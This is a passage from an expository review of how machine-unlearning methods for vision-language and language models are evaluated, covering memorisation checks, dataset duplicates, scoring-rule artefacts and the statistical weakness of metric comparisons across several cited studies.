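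Even that overstates the evidence, because a second seed of the same method on the same dataset usually gives a similar model, so nine taus contain less information than nine independent experiments. If the seeds added nothing, only the three datasets would count and the standard deviation would be 0.28 again. The −0.26 is also one of ten correlations. If the ten were independent, at least one would be this far from zero about 70% of the time. The metrics also don't generally conflict. The first version gives the average of its ten taus as 0.086, but the ten values it lists average 0.178, and both averages are positive.

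Khan and colleagues also repeated the comparison on BLIP-2, another vision-language model, but with only two methods. Two methods form one pair, so tau has to be +1 or −1. The conflict would therefore appear to replicate half the time even if the two metrics were unrelated.

Adding methods would have helped more than adding datasets on which the methods tie. The standard deviation expected by chance falls to 0.35 with six methods and 0.27 with nine.

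### The rebuilt study

Khan and colleagues later rebuilt the study, and the current version of the preprint is dated November 2026. Before interpreting any unlearning score, they now check that the original model learned the forget set, that the scorer measures correctness and that the training code works as intended.

The main experiment replaces all three earlier datasets with MMBench and ScienceQA, which both contain multiple-choice questions about pictures. MLLMU-Bench had failed the memorisation check. Khan and colleagues drew 100 forget questions and 900 retain questions from each new dataset, so one answer now changes forget accuracy by 0.01, instead of 0.033 as with a 30-question set.

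The three backbones, the pretrained models used for fine-tuning, were LLaVA-1.5-7B, BakLLaVA with a Mistral language model, and a LLaVA variant with a Qwen language model. All fine-tuning and unlearning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, here about 0.1% of the parameters. The original model and the retrained reference each trained for eight epochs, or passes through the data.

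Khan and colleagues ran six unlearning methods (gradient ascent, gradient difference, random labels, retain-only fine-tuning, SalUn and NPO) for one epoch at each of three learning rates, which set the size of each update. They used three seeds for LLaVA and BakLLaVA on each dataset, giving 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 unlearned models for each of the four model-dataset pairs. They used one seed for the Qwen model on MMBench, which added 18 models for a total of 234. Qwen narrowly missed the memorisation threshold on ScienceQA, so they excluded it there instead of relaxing the threshold.

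| | First version | Rebuilt study |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned models | 36 | 234 |
| Methods | 4 | 6 |
| Datasets | MLLMU-Bench, UnLOK-VQA, MMUBench | MMBench, ScienceQA |
| Backbones | LLaVA, with a two-method check on BLIP-2 | LLaVA, BakLLaVA, Qwen variant |
| Target for judging the metrics | Correlation with a retrained model, used to weight UQS | D, then activation distance and output divergence |
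| Forget accuracy against activation distance | tau = −0.26 | rho = −0.59 to −0.95 |

The new main target is D, the operating-point distance from the reference. Khan and colleagues computed Spearman's rho between every metric and D in each setting. They resampled the 18 combinations of method and learning rate to get confidence intervals, keeping each combination's seeds together to avoid treating similar models as independent evidence.

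The correlation between forget accuracy and D, the distance from the reference, varied by setting. In four of the five settings, lower forget accuracy went with a greater distance, with a rho of −0.83 for the Qwen model on MMBench and −0.50 for BakLLaVA on MMBench. In the fifth, BakLLaVA on ScienceQA, there was almost no correlation (rho = −0.02).

It would be easy to read the BakLLaVA results as a real difference between the two datasets, but D itself offers another explanation. BakLLaVA's reference on ScienceQA has a forget accuracy of 0.77. Take three unlearned models that all match its retain accuracy:

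| Forget accuracy of the unlearned model | D |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 0.77 | 0.00 |
| 0.57 | 0.20 |

As forget accuracy falls, D falls until the model reaches the reference value of 0.77, then rises again. A rank correlation can't describe this V shape. It is positive if most models in the sample lie above 0.77, negative if most lie below, and close to zero if the two sides balance. Strong updates also reduce retain accuracy, which complicates this further. The confidence intervals for the two BakLLaVA settings also overlap widely, from −0.82 to +0.07 on MMBench and from −0.55 to +0.65 on ScienceQA.

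Khan and colleagues therefore replaced D with the activation distance and the output divergence from the reference, neither of which contains forget accuracy. The difference between the datasets largely disappeared. Lower forget accuracy correlated with larger activation distance in all five settings, with rho between −0.59 and −0.95 and every confidence interval excluding zero. For BakLLaVA on ScienceQA, where D had shown no clear correlation, rho was −0.76 with either target.

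The better data support the first version's central observation that lower forget accuracy tends to go with activations further from the reference's. This doesn't make the original tau reliable, because a weak experiment can point in the right direction by luck. The two results also measure somewhat different things, since the first compares four methods, each with one setting, while the second compares individual models across methods and learning rates. A method that ranks well at one learning rate may rank badly at another, so the new rho doesn't estimate how two metrics would rank methods in general.

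It is also unclear what explains the association. Khan and colleagues note that activation distance and output divergence grow with the size of an update. A larger update usually lowers forget accuracy as well, so either metric could rise as forget accuracy falls simply because some models changed more than others.

The rebuilt study drops the composite score. It says that anyone who reports a combined score should give its components and weights, show how much the result depends on them, and not present the score as proof of erasure. Activation distance, one of the metrics that the first version ranked and combined, is now also a standard against which the study tests forget accuracy. Because the targets changed, a metric could rise or fall between versions without behaving any differently, so its standings in the two versions can't be compared directly.

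### Fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge

In the first version, gradient ascent came last by activation distance on two datasets but first on MMUBench. This difference may be chance, since there was only one seed, but the datasets also contain different kinds of knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classifies MMUBench as a test of real-world knowledge from pretraining and MLLMU-Bench as a test of invented facts added by fine-tuning.

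Chew and colleagues built a benchmark called GEMMU to study this difference, among others. It covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, plus 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks. They fine-tuned models on the invented material, then applied NPO with identical settings to two matched pairs: real and invented people, and real and invented landmarks.

On both LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, performance on the invented people and landmarks dropped sharply within the first epoch of unlearning, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. An average over eight unlearning methods showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, partly because some methods caused almost no forgetting and others made the model collapse.

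This is much better evidence of a real difference than a comparison of two unrelated benchmarks, because the subject matter, method and settings are the same within each pair. But the experiments used only one seed, and each pair differs in more than the stage of training. The training data probably included many pictures and texts about a famous landmark, but only a small set of examples of an invented one, so the slower forgetting could come from that variety as much as from pretraining.

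Chew and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the difference. Let θ₀ be the pretrained model's weights. One score, s_target, measures knowledge of the concept to forget, and another, s_heldout, measures knowledge of other concepts. Forgetting succeeds when s_target falls to a threshold t or below. The *retention cost* is the loss of other knowledge:

cost = s_heldout(θ₀) − s_heldout(θ_unlearned)

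Their Proposition 1 has two parts. If fine-tuning added the target knowledge, the developer can reverse the fine-tuning and return to θ₀, where the knowledge was absent and the cost is zero. If the knowledge was already in θ₀, there is no such point to return to. The score has to fall by γ = s_target(θ₀) − t, and under three assumptions this always has a cost:

- **The target score changes at a limited rate.** Moving the weights by a distance r changes s_target by at most K × r. To reduce the score by γ, the weights must move at least γ ÷ K.
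- **Other knowledge has little room to improve.** The pretrained model is already nearly as good as it can be nearby, so a small move of distance r raises s_heldout by at most ε₀ × r to a first approximation.
- **Every move carries a penalty.** Moving a distance r in any direction puts s_heldout at least μr² ÷ 2 below that first approximation.

The second and third assumptions together make the cost at least μr²/2 − ε₀r. Chew and colleagues also require ε₀ to be less than μγ ÷ 2K, so that the penalty outweighs any possible improvement by the time the weights have moved far enough to forget. Putting in the smallest permitted move, r = γ/K, gives

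cost ≥ μγ² ÷ 2K² − ε₀γ ÷ K > 0

For instance, with invented values of K = 1, μ = 0.4, ε₀ = 0.02 and γ = 0.5, the cost is at least 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If the score has to fall twice as far, the minimum cost rises to 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, more than four times as much.

The bound depends mostly on the third assumption, that any change to the weights damages other knowledge. This is close to the conclusion that forgetting must damage other knowledge. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and call the bound a conditional result, not a universal guarantee.

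The first part of the proposition shows only that a zero-cost solution exists, not that NPO or any other method will find it. The proposition also measures cost from θ₀, so it ignores the loss of anything else the model learned in fine-tuning. In TOFU, for example, returning to the pretrained model would remove what it learned about the authors in the retain set as well as those in the forget set.

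So the theory makes the experimental result plausible but adds little independent evidence for it. The experiment alone shows that two datasets can give different results without either being faulty. After one epoch, a researcher testing NPO on invented people might conclude that it works quickly, while one testing it on real people might conclude that it barely works, and both could be right about their own data.

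### The same knowledge in different tasks

Two datasets may also test the same facts with different types of question. GEMMU tests each concept with multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and free-text questions. These are the results for NPO on LLaVA, after a search for suitable settings, on held-out, text-only questions about the real concepts. The first two rows give accuracy in per cent, and the third gives ROUGE-L, the overlap with the correct answer, multiplied by 100.

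| Task | Forget set before | Forget set after | Retain set before | Retain set after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 79.9 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 77.9 |
| Fill in the blank | 70.9 | 43.4 | 65.8 | 51.1 |
| Free text | 70.5 | 22.8 | 68.8 | 23.5 |

After NPO, the model's multiple-choice score on the forget set barely fell, while its free-text score fell by two thirds. Free-text performance on the retain set fell by nearly as much, so most of the conflict between the two tasks seems to come from general damage to how the model writes, and little from selective forgetting. A researcher who saw only the forget-set scores might instead infer that NPO had suppressed the written answers and left the underlying knowledge intact. There is some sign of selective forgetting in the fill-in-the-blank scores, which fell by 27.5 points on the forget set and 14.7 on the retain set.

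Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found similar conflicts in text-only models. They compared Zephyr-7B with copies unlearned by RMU and NPO, using the first 100 biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. For each question, they searched for the shortest string of tokens that made the model produce the correct answer when added to the prompt. A search succeeded if the string was shorter than a set limit, so a high success rate means the correct answer is easy to elicit.

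Feng and colleagues defined "produce the correct answer" in three ways, and the verdict on unlearning changed with the definition:

| Task | What counts as correct | Success rate compared with the model before unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | The correct letter is more probable than the other three letters | Slightly lower for RMU and NPO |
| Option | The correct letter is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary | Much lower for RMU and NPO |
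| Generate | The model writes out the correct answer's text | RMU lower in biology and cybersecurity; NPO tends to be higher |

The success rates can't be compared across rows because each task had its own limit on string length. Within a row, it is fair to compare the unlearned models with the original, and the result differs in each of the three rows even though the unlearned models are the same.

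Part of the large fall on the "option" task may reflect a change in the form of the reply, which would help explain the gap between the first two rows. If unlearning makes a model likely to begin its reply with something other than a letter, the model will fail this task even if it still gives the correct letter a higher probability than the other three.

The increase for NPO on the third task is harder to interpret. NPO trains a model to make forget-set answers less likely, so it probably didn't add any knowledge of biology or cybersecurity. More likely, the update made the model easier to steer with a short string. If so, the success rate measures ease of steering as well as knowledge, so a lower rate for RMU is also ambiguous.

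Even for a single multiple-choice question, the result can depend on how the model's answer is computed. An experimenter can show the model all the options and take the letter with the highest probability, or show only the question and compare the average log-probability per token of each answer's text. Feng and colleagues briefly fine-tuned unlearned models to see whether their knowledge of biology would return. Accuracy tended to return to the original model's level when measured by the letter method, but it didn't recover in the same way when measured by the text method, particularly for NPO models.

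These are real differences in behaviour, since choosing a letter and producing a sentence are different abilities. A result from one format becomes misleading when a researcher treats it as a measure of everything the model knows. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for several formats side by side, and argue that a model hasn't unlearned something if it can still generate it in another format. That standard is sensible when the goal is to prevent disclosure. For the stricter goal of matching a retrained model, researchers should test the retrained model in the same formats, because a fact that it can also produce in another format is not evidence of incomplete forgetting.

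### What a reversal between datasets can establish

MANU, a method that removes selected neurons, did better than gradient difference on MLLMU-Bench. On GEMMU, Chew and colleagues ranked gradient difference first of nine methods for LLaVA and second for Qwen, with MANU sixth and fifth. The order may have reversed because MANU works better on invented facts and gradient difference on real ones. It may also have reversed because GEMMU tests forgetting on new pictures and reworded questions, or because it searches for suitable settings for each method, whereas MLLMU-Bench applies the same settings to all. The matched pairs within GEMMU can give better evidence about the effect of the knowledge's source because they keep the method and settings fixed.

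Before looking for a cause, a researcher should check that the reversal is larger than chance would produce. Suppose method A's forget accuracy is 6 points higher than method B's on one dataset and 4 points lower on another. Each dataset has 100 questions, and the true accuracies are all near 0.80. The relevant quantity is the change in the gap, which is 10 points. It involves four measured accuracies, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is

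√(4 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.08

The 10-point change is only 1.25 standard errors, which is weak evidence that the datasets differ. With 256 questions per dataset, the standard error would be 0.05, and the same change would be two standard errors. Researchers normally test both methods on the same questions, so comparing the results question by question can reduce the error, but variation between training runs adds to it.

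If the reversal holds up with more questions and runs, it refutes any claim that one method is generally better at making models forget. It can't show which dataset's ranking is right, because the right ranking may differ between the two kinds of material. It also can't show that either metric is faulty.

Datasets can also agree because of a mistake in the code they share, which may produce the same conflict between metrics on all of them. If the first version of the Khan study did break ties by a fixed order of methods, its forget-accuracy rankings on UnLOK-VQA and MLLMU-Bench would have matched perfectly, even though neither ranking contained any information.

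A reversal also does not show how much either method forgot. Suppose A and B have D values of 0.02 and 0.03 on one dataset and 0.03 and 0.02 on the other. Their order reverses, so tau between the datasets is −1, but both methods are very close to the retrained reference on both datasets. If the values were instead 0.40 and 0.50 on one dataset and 0.50 and 0.40 on the other, tau would still be −1, but both methods would be far from the reference.

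## Had the model learned the material before it was asked to forget it?

An unlearned model may be close to the retrained reference only because the original model already was. If fine-tuning never taught the model the forget set, the original model and the reference are nearly the same. The best method would then leave the weights unchanged, because any update could only move the model away from the reference.

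This alone can make two metrics conflict. In an invented example, the original model answers 20% of the forget questions correctly and the reference answers 19%:

| Model | Forget accuracy | Activation distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 3 |
| Method A, small update | 0.17 | 10 |
| Method B, large update | 0.02 | 60 |

B ranks first if lower forget accuracy counts as better, but A ranks first by activation distance, so tau is −1. The model had no knowledge of the forget set to remove, so B only did more damage than A. The two methods might rank in the same order on both metrics if they were tested on a dataset that the original model had learned.

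Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, measured the damage that such an update does. They took 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors and split 15 questions about each into three groups of five. The model trained on two of the groups and never saw the third. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, once on a group that the model had learned and once on that group plus the unseen one. These are the average answer probabilities:

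| | Before unlearning | After a request for learned facts only | After a request that adds unseen facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned facts in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Retain set | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The unseen facts hardly changed the forgetting, but they made the loss of retained knowledge much worse. To a first approximation, a gradient-ascent step of size η changes the loss on any other set of questions by

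η × ⟨gradient on the forget set, gradient on the other set⟩

where the brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. The gradient on the unseen facts overlapped with the retain set's gradient far more than the gradient on the learned facts did. The size of the gradients probably contributes too. The loss on an answer token of probability p changes with that token's raw score at a rate of 1 − p. This is 0.01 for a token at 0.99 and 0.95 for a token at 0.05, so facts that the model doesn't know dominate the early updates.

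The extra damage to the retain set looks minor when measured by ROUGE-L (0.609 against 0.640). A researcher using text overlap would therefore disagree with one using answer probability about whether the unseen facts mattered.

### Floors and ceilings

The useful range for an unlearning score runs from the original model's value to the reference model's. When the two values are close, noise largely determines how unlearning methods rank. The width of the range depends on the metric as well as the dataset.

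Chew and colleagues checked that their models knew GEMMU's real people, landmarks, cars and fruits before unlearning. On questions with a picture, LLaVA scored 74.9% on multiple choice but only 15.8 on free text, where the score is ROUGE-L multiplied by 100. Two of their methods were gradient difference and IDK, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know:

| Forget-set questions about real concepts | Before unlearning | Gradient difference | IDK |
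|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, with picture | 74.9 | 4.3 | 60.8 |
| Free text, with picture | 15.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Free text, concept named and no picture | 70.5 | 0.0 | 42.5 |

The two methods tie on free text with a picture, where the model already scored low before unlearning. They are 42 points apart on free text without a picture, where the model started at 70.5. The picture itself may explain part of the change in the gap, since a method can break the link between a face and a name but leave the facts about that name intact.

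A model that guessed on four-option multiple-choice questions would get 25% right, so a score of 4.3% doesn't indicate ignorance. The model either avoids the correct option or no longer gives a usable answer.

Differences in how well a model has memorised the forget set can also cause a real reversal in the ranking of unlearning methods. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports that unlearning generally gets harder as memorisation increases, but that random labels and SalUn do better on highly memorised examples. Both methods train the model towards wrong answers, which lowers its forget accuracy and brings it closer to a reference model that fails on those examples. The reference model still does well on weakly memorised examples because it can generalise to them without having seen them, so lowering accuracy there moves the unlearned model further from the reference.

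### The memorisation check

The memorisation check in the rebuilt study by Khan and colleagues has three conditions:

FA(original) − FA(reference) ≥ 0.15

|RA(original) − RA(reference)| ≤ 0.03

no question appears in both the forget set and the retain set

The left side of the first condition is the *memorisation gap*. The original model's accuracy alone would not be enough. On MMBench, LLaVA answers 99 questions correctly, but the reference answers 81, so only about 18 questions show what the forget set taught the model. The second condition guards against a badly trained reference, which could do worse on the forget questions just because it is a worse model.

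The five settings that passed had gaps of 0.18 to 0.21. On MLLMU-Bench, the original model scored 0.189 and the reference 0.062, which gives a gap of 0.127.

That exclusion depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.10, MLLMU-Bench would meet the first condition, and so would the Qwen model on ScienceQA, which had a gap of 0.14. At 0.19, three of the five accepted settings would fail. The gaps are also uncertain. If the original model gets every question right that the reference does, a gap of 0.18 on 100 questions has a standard error of

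√(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 100) = 0.04

so the difference between 0.14 and 0.18 could easily be chance.

In the rebuilt study, MLLMU-Bench is better described as narrowly missing the threshold than as having taught the model nothing. The original model failed more than 80% of its forget questions, and those questions can't show any forgetting. That doesn't make the dataset unusable at every threshold, because there is a similar limitation on MMBench, where the 81 questions that the reference also gets right provide little information about memorisation. On both datasets, the gap between the original model and the reference is less than a fifth of the questions.

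The evidence against the first version of the study is stronger. On MLLMU-Bench, its forget accuracies were zero, but retain accuracy was only 0.02 (seed 42), even after retain-only fine-tuning. Damage from unlearning is therefore an unlikely explanation, which leaves a failure to learn the answers or a faulty scorer. On UnLOK-VQA, retain and forget accuracy were both 1.00. If the reference would also have scored 1.00 on the forget set, forget accuracy could not have moved any closer to it.

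No retrained reference exists for knowledge from pretraining, so an experimenter can only confirm before unlearning that the model answers questions about it well, as Chew and colleagues did.

### Duplicates and coding errors

A model can also fail the check because of how the experimenter prepared the data. Khan and colleagues found that MMBench's 4,377 rows contain only 1,175 unique questions, so a random split by row puts copies of the same question in both sets.

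The leak can be large. Suppose that each question has four copies and an experimenter draws 100 forget rows and 900 retain rows at random. Each of the other three copies of a forget question has a 20.6% chance of being in the retain set. The chance that at least one of them is there is

1 − 0.794³ = 0.50

The reference would then train on about half of the forget questions, which would raise its forget accuracy and shrink the memorisation gap. Gradient difference would lower the probability of an answer through one copy and raise it through another. Splitting by unique question prevents both problems.

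For the errors that they deliberately put into their training code, Khan and colleagues measured how much the original model gained on the forget questions in particular:

| Training code | Forget-specific gain |
|---|---|
| Correct | +0.31 |
| Stopped after one epoch | +0.02 |
| Unmasked loss | −0.04 |

In this kind of fine-tuning, the loss should count only the answer, so a mask excludes the rest of the prompt from it. Without the mask, the model also trains to predict the question. If the question and options take up 60 tokens and the answer is one letter, the answer supplies only one of the 61 terms in the loss.

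Neither mistake produced an error message. An experimenter who then ran an unlearning method would see low forget accuracy and might attribute it to the method. The one-epoch result is also relevant to the first version of the study, which trained its original model for a single epoch.

Khan and colleagues tested two other suspected errors and found that neither did any harm. A plausible fault in the code is therefore a reason to run the experiment with and without it, but not enough on its own to dismiss a result.

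### Why models fail to learn about invented people

MLLMU-Bench's trouble goes beyond one team's training code. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA on the full MLLMU-Bench and on FIUBench, another benchmark of fictitious people. The models rarely reproduced personal details such as names and jobs exactly. Kwon and colleagues call this a "stage 1 failure" because it happens before unlearning begins.

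They next measured the probability of the correct name after the words "The name of the person in the image is". They compared the two benchmarks with one that they built themselves, ReMem. The figures are percentages:

| Training data | Average probability per token | Average over the least likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FIUBench | 4.25 | 0.05 |
| MLLMU-Bench | 9.76 | 0.41 |
| ReMem | 33.65 | 7.33 |

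The first column is a geometric mean (the inverse of perplexity). The second covers the least likely 10% of tokens, which shows when a model can predict part of a name but hasn't learned all of it.

Kwon and colleagues also used *causal tracing* to look for where a model retrieves a fact. They replaced the words for the subject with an unrelated entity, which disrupted the answer. They then restored the model's internal states from the undisturbed run, layer by layer, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. For public figures LLaVA had already learned about, restoring some layers produced a clear recovery. The recovery was weak or scattered after training on FIUBench or MLLMU-Bench, but strong in the early layers after training on ReMem.

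If a model gives the correct answer almost no probability even in the undisturbed run, tracing has almost nothing to recover. Weak traces then largely reflect the low probabilities already shown in the table, so they add little new evidence.

Two small experiments, each using questions about a single invented person, suggest possible causes. In one, Kwon and colleagues raised the number of training questions from 20 to 200, and exact recall improved markedly. Perplexity generally fell up to 160 questions but jumped at 180, which they interpret as overfitting. If every run had the same number of epochs, more questions also meant more weight updates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more varied questions from the effect of more updates.

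In the other, they varied the type of question. A single-hop question names the person and asks for a detail. A multi-hop question shows only the picture, so the model has to work out who the person is before it can recall the detail. FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench contain only multi-hop questions. With the total number of training questions held constant, performance on both types peaked when 70% were single-hop. One person is too small a sample to establish 70% as the best share, but the result suggests that models learn multi-hop questions better when they also practise recalling the details separately.

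ReMem applies both lessons. It has 20 fictitious people with 100 questions and 100 images each, in the 70:30 mix. Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's exact-match score from 13.3% to 91.5%. The fine-tuned model scored 81.3% on held-out questions with new wording and pictures. These gains leave a wide range in which to compare unlearning methods.

Even on ReMem, one metric stays close to its floor. *Exposure* ranks the true value of a detail, such as a job, among all the values that appear in the dataset:

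Exposure = 100 × (number of candidates − rank) ÷ (number of candidates − 1)

Kwon and colleagues took NPO's Exposure score of about 52 on single-hop questions with the 7B model as a warning that it may only have masked the knowledge, but the score is weak evidence of that. A model that knew nothing would score 50, because it would rank the true value in the middle on average, and all five methods scored between 51.9 and 54.9. Exposure also seems to miss knowledge that the model still has. After DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal, the model still gave the exact detail for 42% of the forget questions. If the true value had ranked first in those cases and in the middle in the rest, Exposure would have been 71.

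### Learning the question without the fact

A model can pass the memorisation check without learning the facts. Khan and colleagues asked the forget questions again with the answer options moved by one or two positions, which changes the correct letter but leaves the content alone. The gap between the original model and the reference shrank in every setting:

| Model and dataset | Gap, original order | Gap, options rotated |
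|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MMBench | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| BakLLaVA, MMBench | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| BakLLaVA, ScienceQA | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Qwen, MMBench | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, ScienceQA | 0.14 | 0.09 |

On MMBench, the original LLaVA model's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.88, while Khan and colleagues report that the reference model's accuracy did not change. Much of what LLaVA and BakLLaVA had learned was therefore tied to the order of the options. The gap measured with rotated options may understate what they knew, because a model could give a memorised letter instead of an answer it would otherwise have worked out from the picture.

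If Khan and colleagues had applied their 0.15 threshold to the rotated questions, all four LLaVA and BakLLaVA settings would have failed. They recommend reporting the gap on both the training questions and held-out variants.

For these models, a fall in forget accuracy may mean only that an update erased the link between a question and a letter. A free-text test of the same facts might show almost no change, because the model had learned few of them. The two metrics would then disagree, and a researcher who hadn't checked the rotated questions could mistake the unchanged free-text score for incomplete forgetting. Training on several option orders can reduce the problem, but when Khan and colleagues trained LLaVA this way, the gap was still 0.14 on an order it had never seen.

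## Can the scoring rule create the disagreement?

Every accuracy figure depends on a rule that marks a model's output right or wrong. Two researchers can test the same model on the same questions and report different forget accuracies because their rules differ. Activation distance doesn't use such a rule, so changing the rule can create or remove a disagreement between forget accuracy and activation distance.

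### The scorer audit

Khan and colleagues compared three rules on 20 LLaVA models per dataset:

- **Letter scores** take the option letter with the highest score as the next token.
- **The strict rule** reads the written reply and accepts it if it starts with the correct letter or is identical to the correct option's text.
- **The lenient rule** accepts a reply if the correct letter appears anywhere in it.

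When the prompt listed the options, the three rules ranked the models almost identically, with a tau-b between 0.89 and 1.0. Some evaluation pipelines leave the options out, and the lenient rule fails there because the model tends to write words instead of a letter, and ordinary text contains most of the letters from A to D. For example, a rule that ignores case would match all four letters in "a black cat beside a door".

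By this rule, LLaVA scored 0.87 on MMBench before any fine-tuning. Khan and colleagues tested the rule with a *placebo*, applying it in the same way but treating a wrong letter as the correct one. A rule that detects correct answers should give the placebo a much lower score, but the placebo scored 0.84. Since the two scores add up to 1.71, the rule must have accepted both letters on at least 71% of the questions. Comparing the reply with the correct option's text instead, again without options in the prompt, gave a score of 0.15.

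Khan and colleagues then applied the lenient rule, without options, to their fine-tuned models. The memorisation gap had been 0.18 on both datasets with letter scoring, but it fell to 0.04 on MMBench and −0.01 on ScienceQA. Both datasets would have failed the memorisation check, although the models had learned the material.

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the MMBench result. Suppose the rule accepts every correct reply and also a share b of the incorrect ones. Then

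lenient score = true accuracy + b × (1 − true accuracy)

and the gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − b. With b = 0.84, a gap of 0.18 becomes 0.03. Some of the loss may have another cause, because these models had learned to answer with the options in view, so removing the options changes the task as well as the score.

The fault also affects the ranking of unlearned models. Across 12 models trained at the two higher learning rates, the range of forget accuracy narrowed from 0.18–0.97 to 0.44–0.87. On MMBench, the correct letter scored only 0.008 above the placebo on average, or less than one question in 100. The correlation between such a score and activation distance would depend more on how the models write than on what they have forgotten.

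The lenient rule can mislead even when the prompt lists the options. At the highest learning rate on MMBench, NPO had a forget accuracy of 0.67 by letter scores but 0.90 by the lenient rule, because its replies listed several letters. The reference scored 0.81 by letter scores and probably scores about the same by the lenient rule, because its replies are well formed. NPO therefore forgot too much by letter scores (0.14 below the reference) and too little by the lenient rule (about 0.09 above it). A researcher would weaken the update in the first case and strengthen it in the second.

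A placebo only reveals scoring rules that accept too many answers. A rule that rejects correct answers gives both letters a low score, so Khan and colleagues recommend also testing the scorer on answers known to be correct or incorrect.

### Text overlap and facts

Rules for free text have a similar problem. *Token F1* compares the words of a reply with those of the correct answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

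Precision is the share of the reply's tokens that appear in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's tokens that appear in the reply. Khan and colleagues trained LLaVA until it had memorised 37 forget-set and 60 retain-set biographies from MLLMU-Bench, and trained a reference on the 60 alone. They scored the replies by F1 and by whether they named the right person:

| Scoring rule | Original model | Reference | Gap |
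|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right person | 0.622 | 0.000 | 0.622 |
| Token F1 | 0.452 | 0.276 | 0.176 |

The original model named 23 of the 37 people, and the reference model named none. The reference model still got an F1 of 0.276 because biographies share much of their wording.

Scoring by F1 can change the ranking because some models get more credit than others for shared wording. Suppose one unlearned model writes a fluent biography of the wrong person and another replies "I don't know". They tie under a rule that checks only whether the answer names the right person, since neither does. Under F1, the refusal scores near zero and so appears to show more thorough forgetting, although the fluent wrong answer is closer to the reference model's behaviour.

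In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) choose the scoring rule to suit the form of the answer. On TOFU, where a long false reply can have a high ROUGE-L score, they use an *entailment score*, in which a second language model judges whether the reply implies the correct answer. The answers to MUSE's news questions are short keywords, so ROUGE-L recall works well there.

Overlap can also be low when the reply still contains the fact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, applied NPO to a small Llama model trained on TOFU. One forget question asks which language the fictitious author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. Before unlearning, the model answered with a long sentence about writing in English for a global audience. After unlearning, it replied "She mainly writes in English." ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20 and answer probability from 0.98 to 0.06, so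 both metrics indicated successful forgetting.

English is an easy guess that a retrained model might also make, so this example is weak evidence on its own. The study's wider comparison is better evidence, because a language model judge rated NPO's replies as considerably closer in meaning to the original answers than the retrained model's replies were.

The proposed explanation is a *squeezing effect*. The probabilities of all replies must add up to one, so when training pushes one reply down, others rise, mostly those that were already likely, which are often paraphrases. Suppose the original wording has a probability of 0.90, paraphrases of it 0.06 and all other replies 0.04. Unlearning reduces the original wording to 0.06, and the other replies share the remaining 0.94 in their old proportions. The paraphrases rise to 0.56, so the chance that the model states the fact in any wording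 falls only from 0.96 to 0.62.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that this failure doesn't come from metric artefacts. They are right that the model produces the paraphrases, but the inference that it has forgotten the fact is an artefact, because the two metrics only showed that it had lost one sentence.

Scoring rules differ even more on gibberish. In the same study, a model unlearned by gradient ascent answered a question by repeating the word "always". Its ROUGE-L and answer probability were both zero, the best possible result if lower is better. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used the model DeepSeek-reasoner to grade replies from 0 to 10 for relevance, rejection and helpfulness. On WMDP's biology questions, gradient ascent scored 0.00 on all three, the worst possible result.

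One approach rewards the absence of the answer, while the other rewards a coherent refusal. Liao and colleagues' own method, which trains the model to reason about a request and then refuse it, scored between 6.56 and 7.75 on the same questions. DeepSeek-reasoner also wrote the refusals used for training, which may have favoured that method. A retrained reference model that politely guessed wrong would presumably score badly for rejection, so these grades are better suited to measuring non-disclosure than similarity to a retrained model.

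### Multiple choice against free answers

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on WMDP with both multiple-choice and free-answer questions. NPO and RMU were almost level on multiple choice, with accuracies of 0.28 and 0.27, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. On free answers, scored by entailment, NPO got 0.02 and RMU 0.16, compared with 0.70 for the original model. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.01–0.03 for NPO and 0.14–0.18 for RMU, don't overlap, so the difference isn't the result of testing too few questions.

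The choice of judge doesn't explain the disagreement either. Fan and colleagues repeated the scoring with a larger entailment model and with GPT-4o-mini. The scores changed somewhat, but the 12 methods ranked in the same order under all three judges, apart from ties.

NPO's low free-answer score does not establish that it removed more knowledge than RMU, because the score at least partly reflects general damage. NPO had pushed the scores of all four option letters down to similar low values, while RMU had kept them closer to the original model's and changed their order. NPO's free answer to one sample question repeated a fragment of nonsense, and it scored 0.46 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, against RMU's 0.60. RMU's 0.16 is also hard to interpret, because WMDP has no retrained reference to show how often a model without the knowledge would answer correctly.

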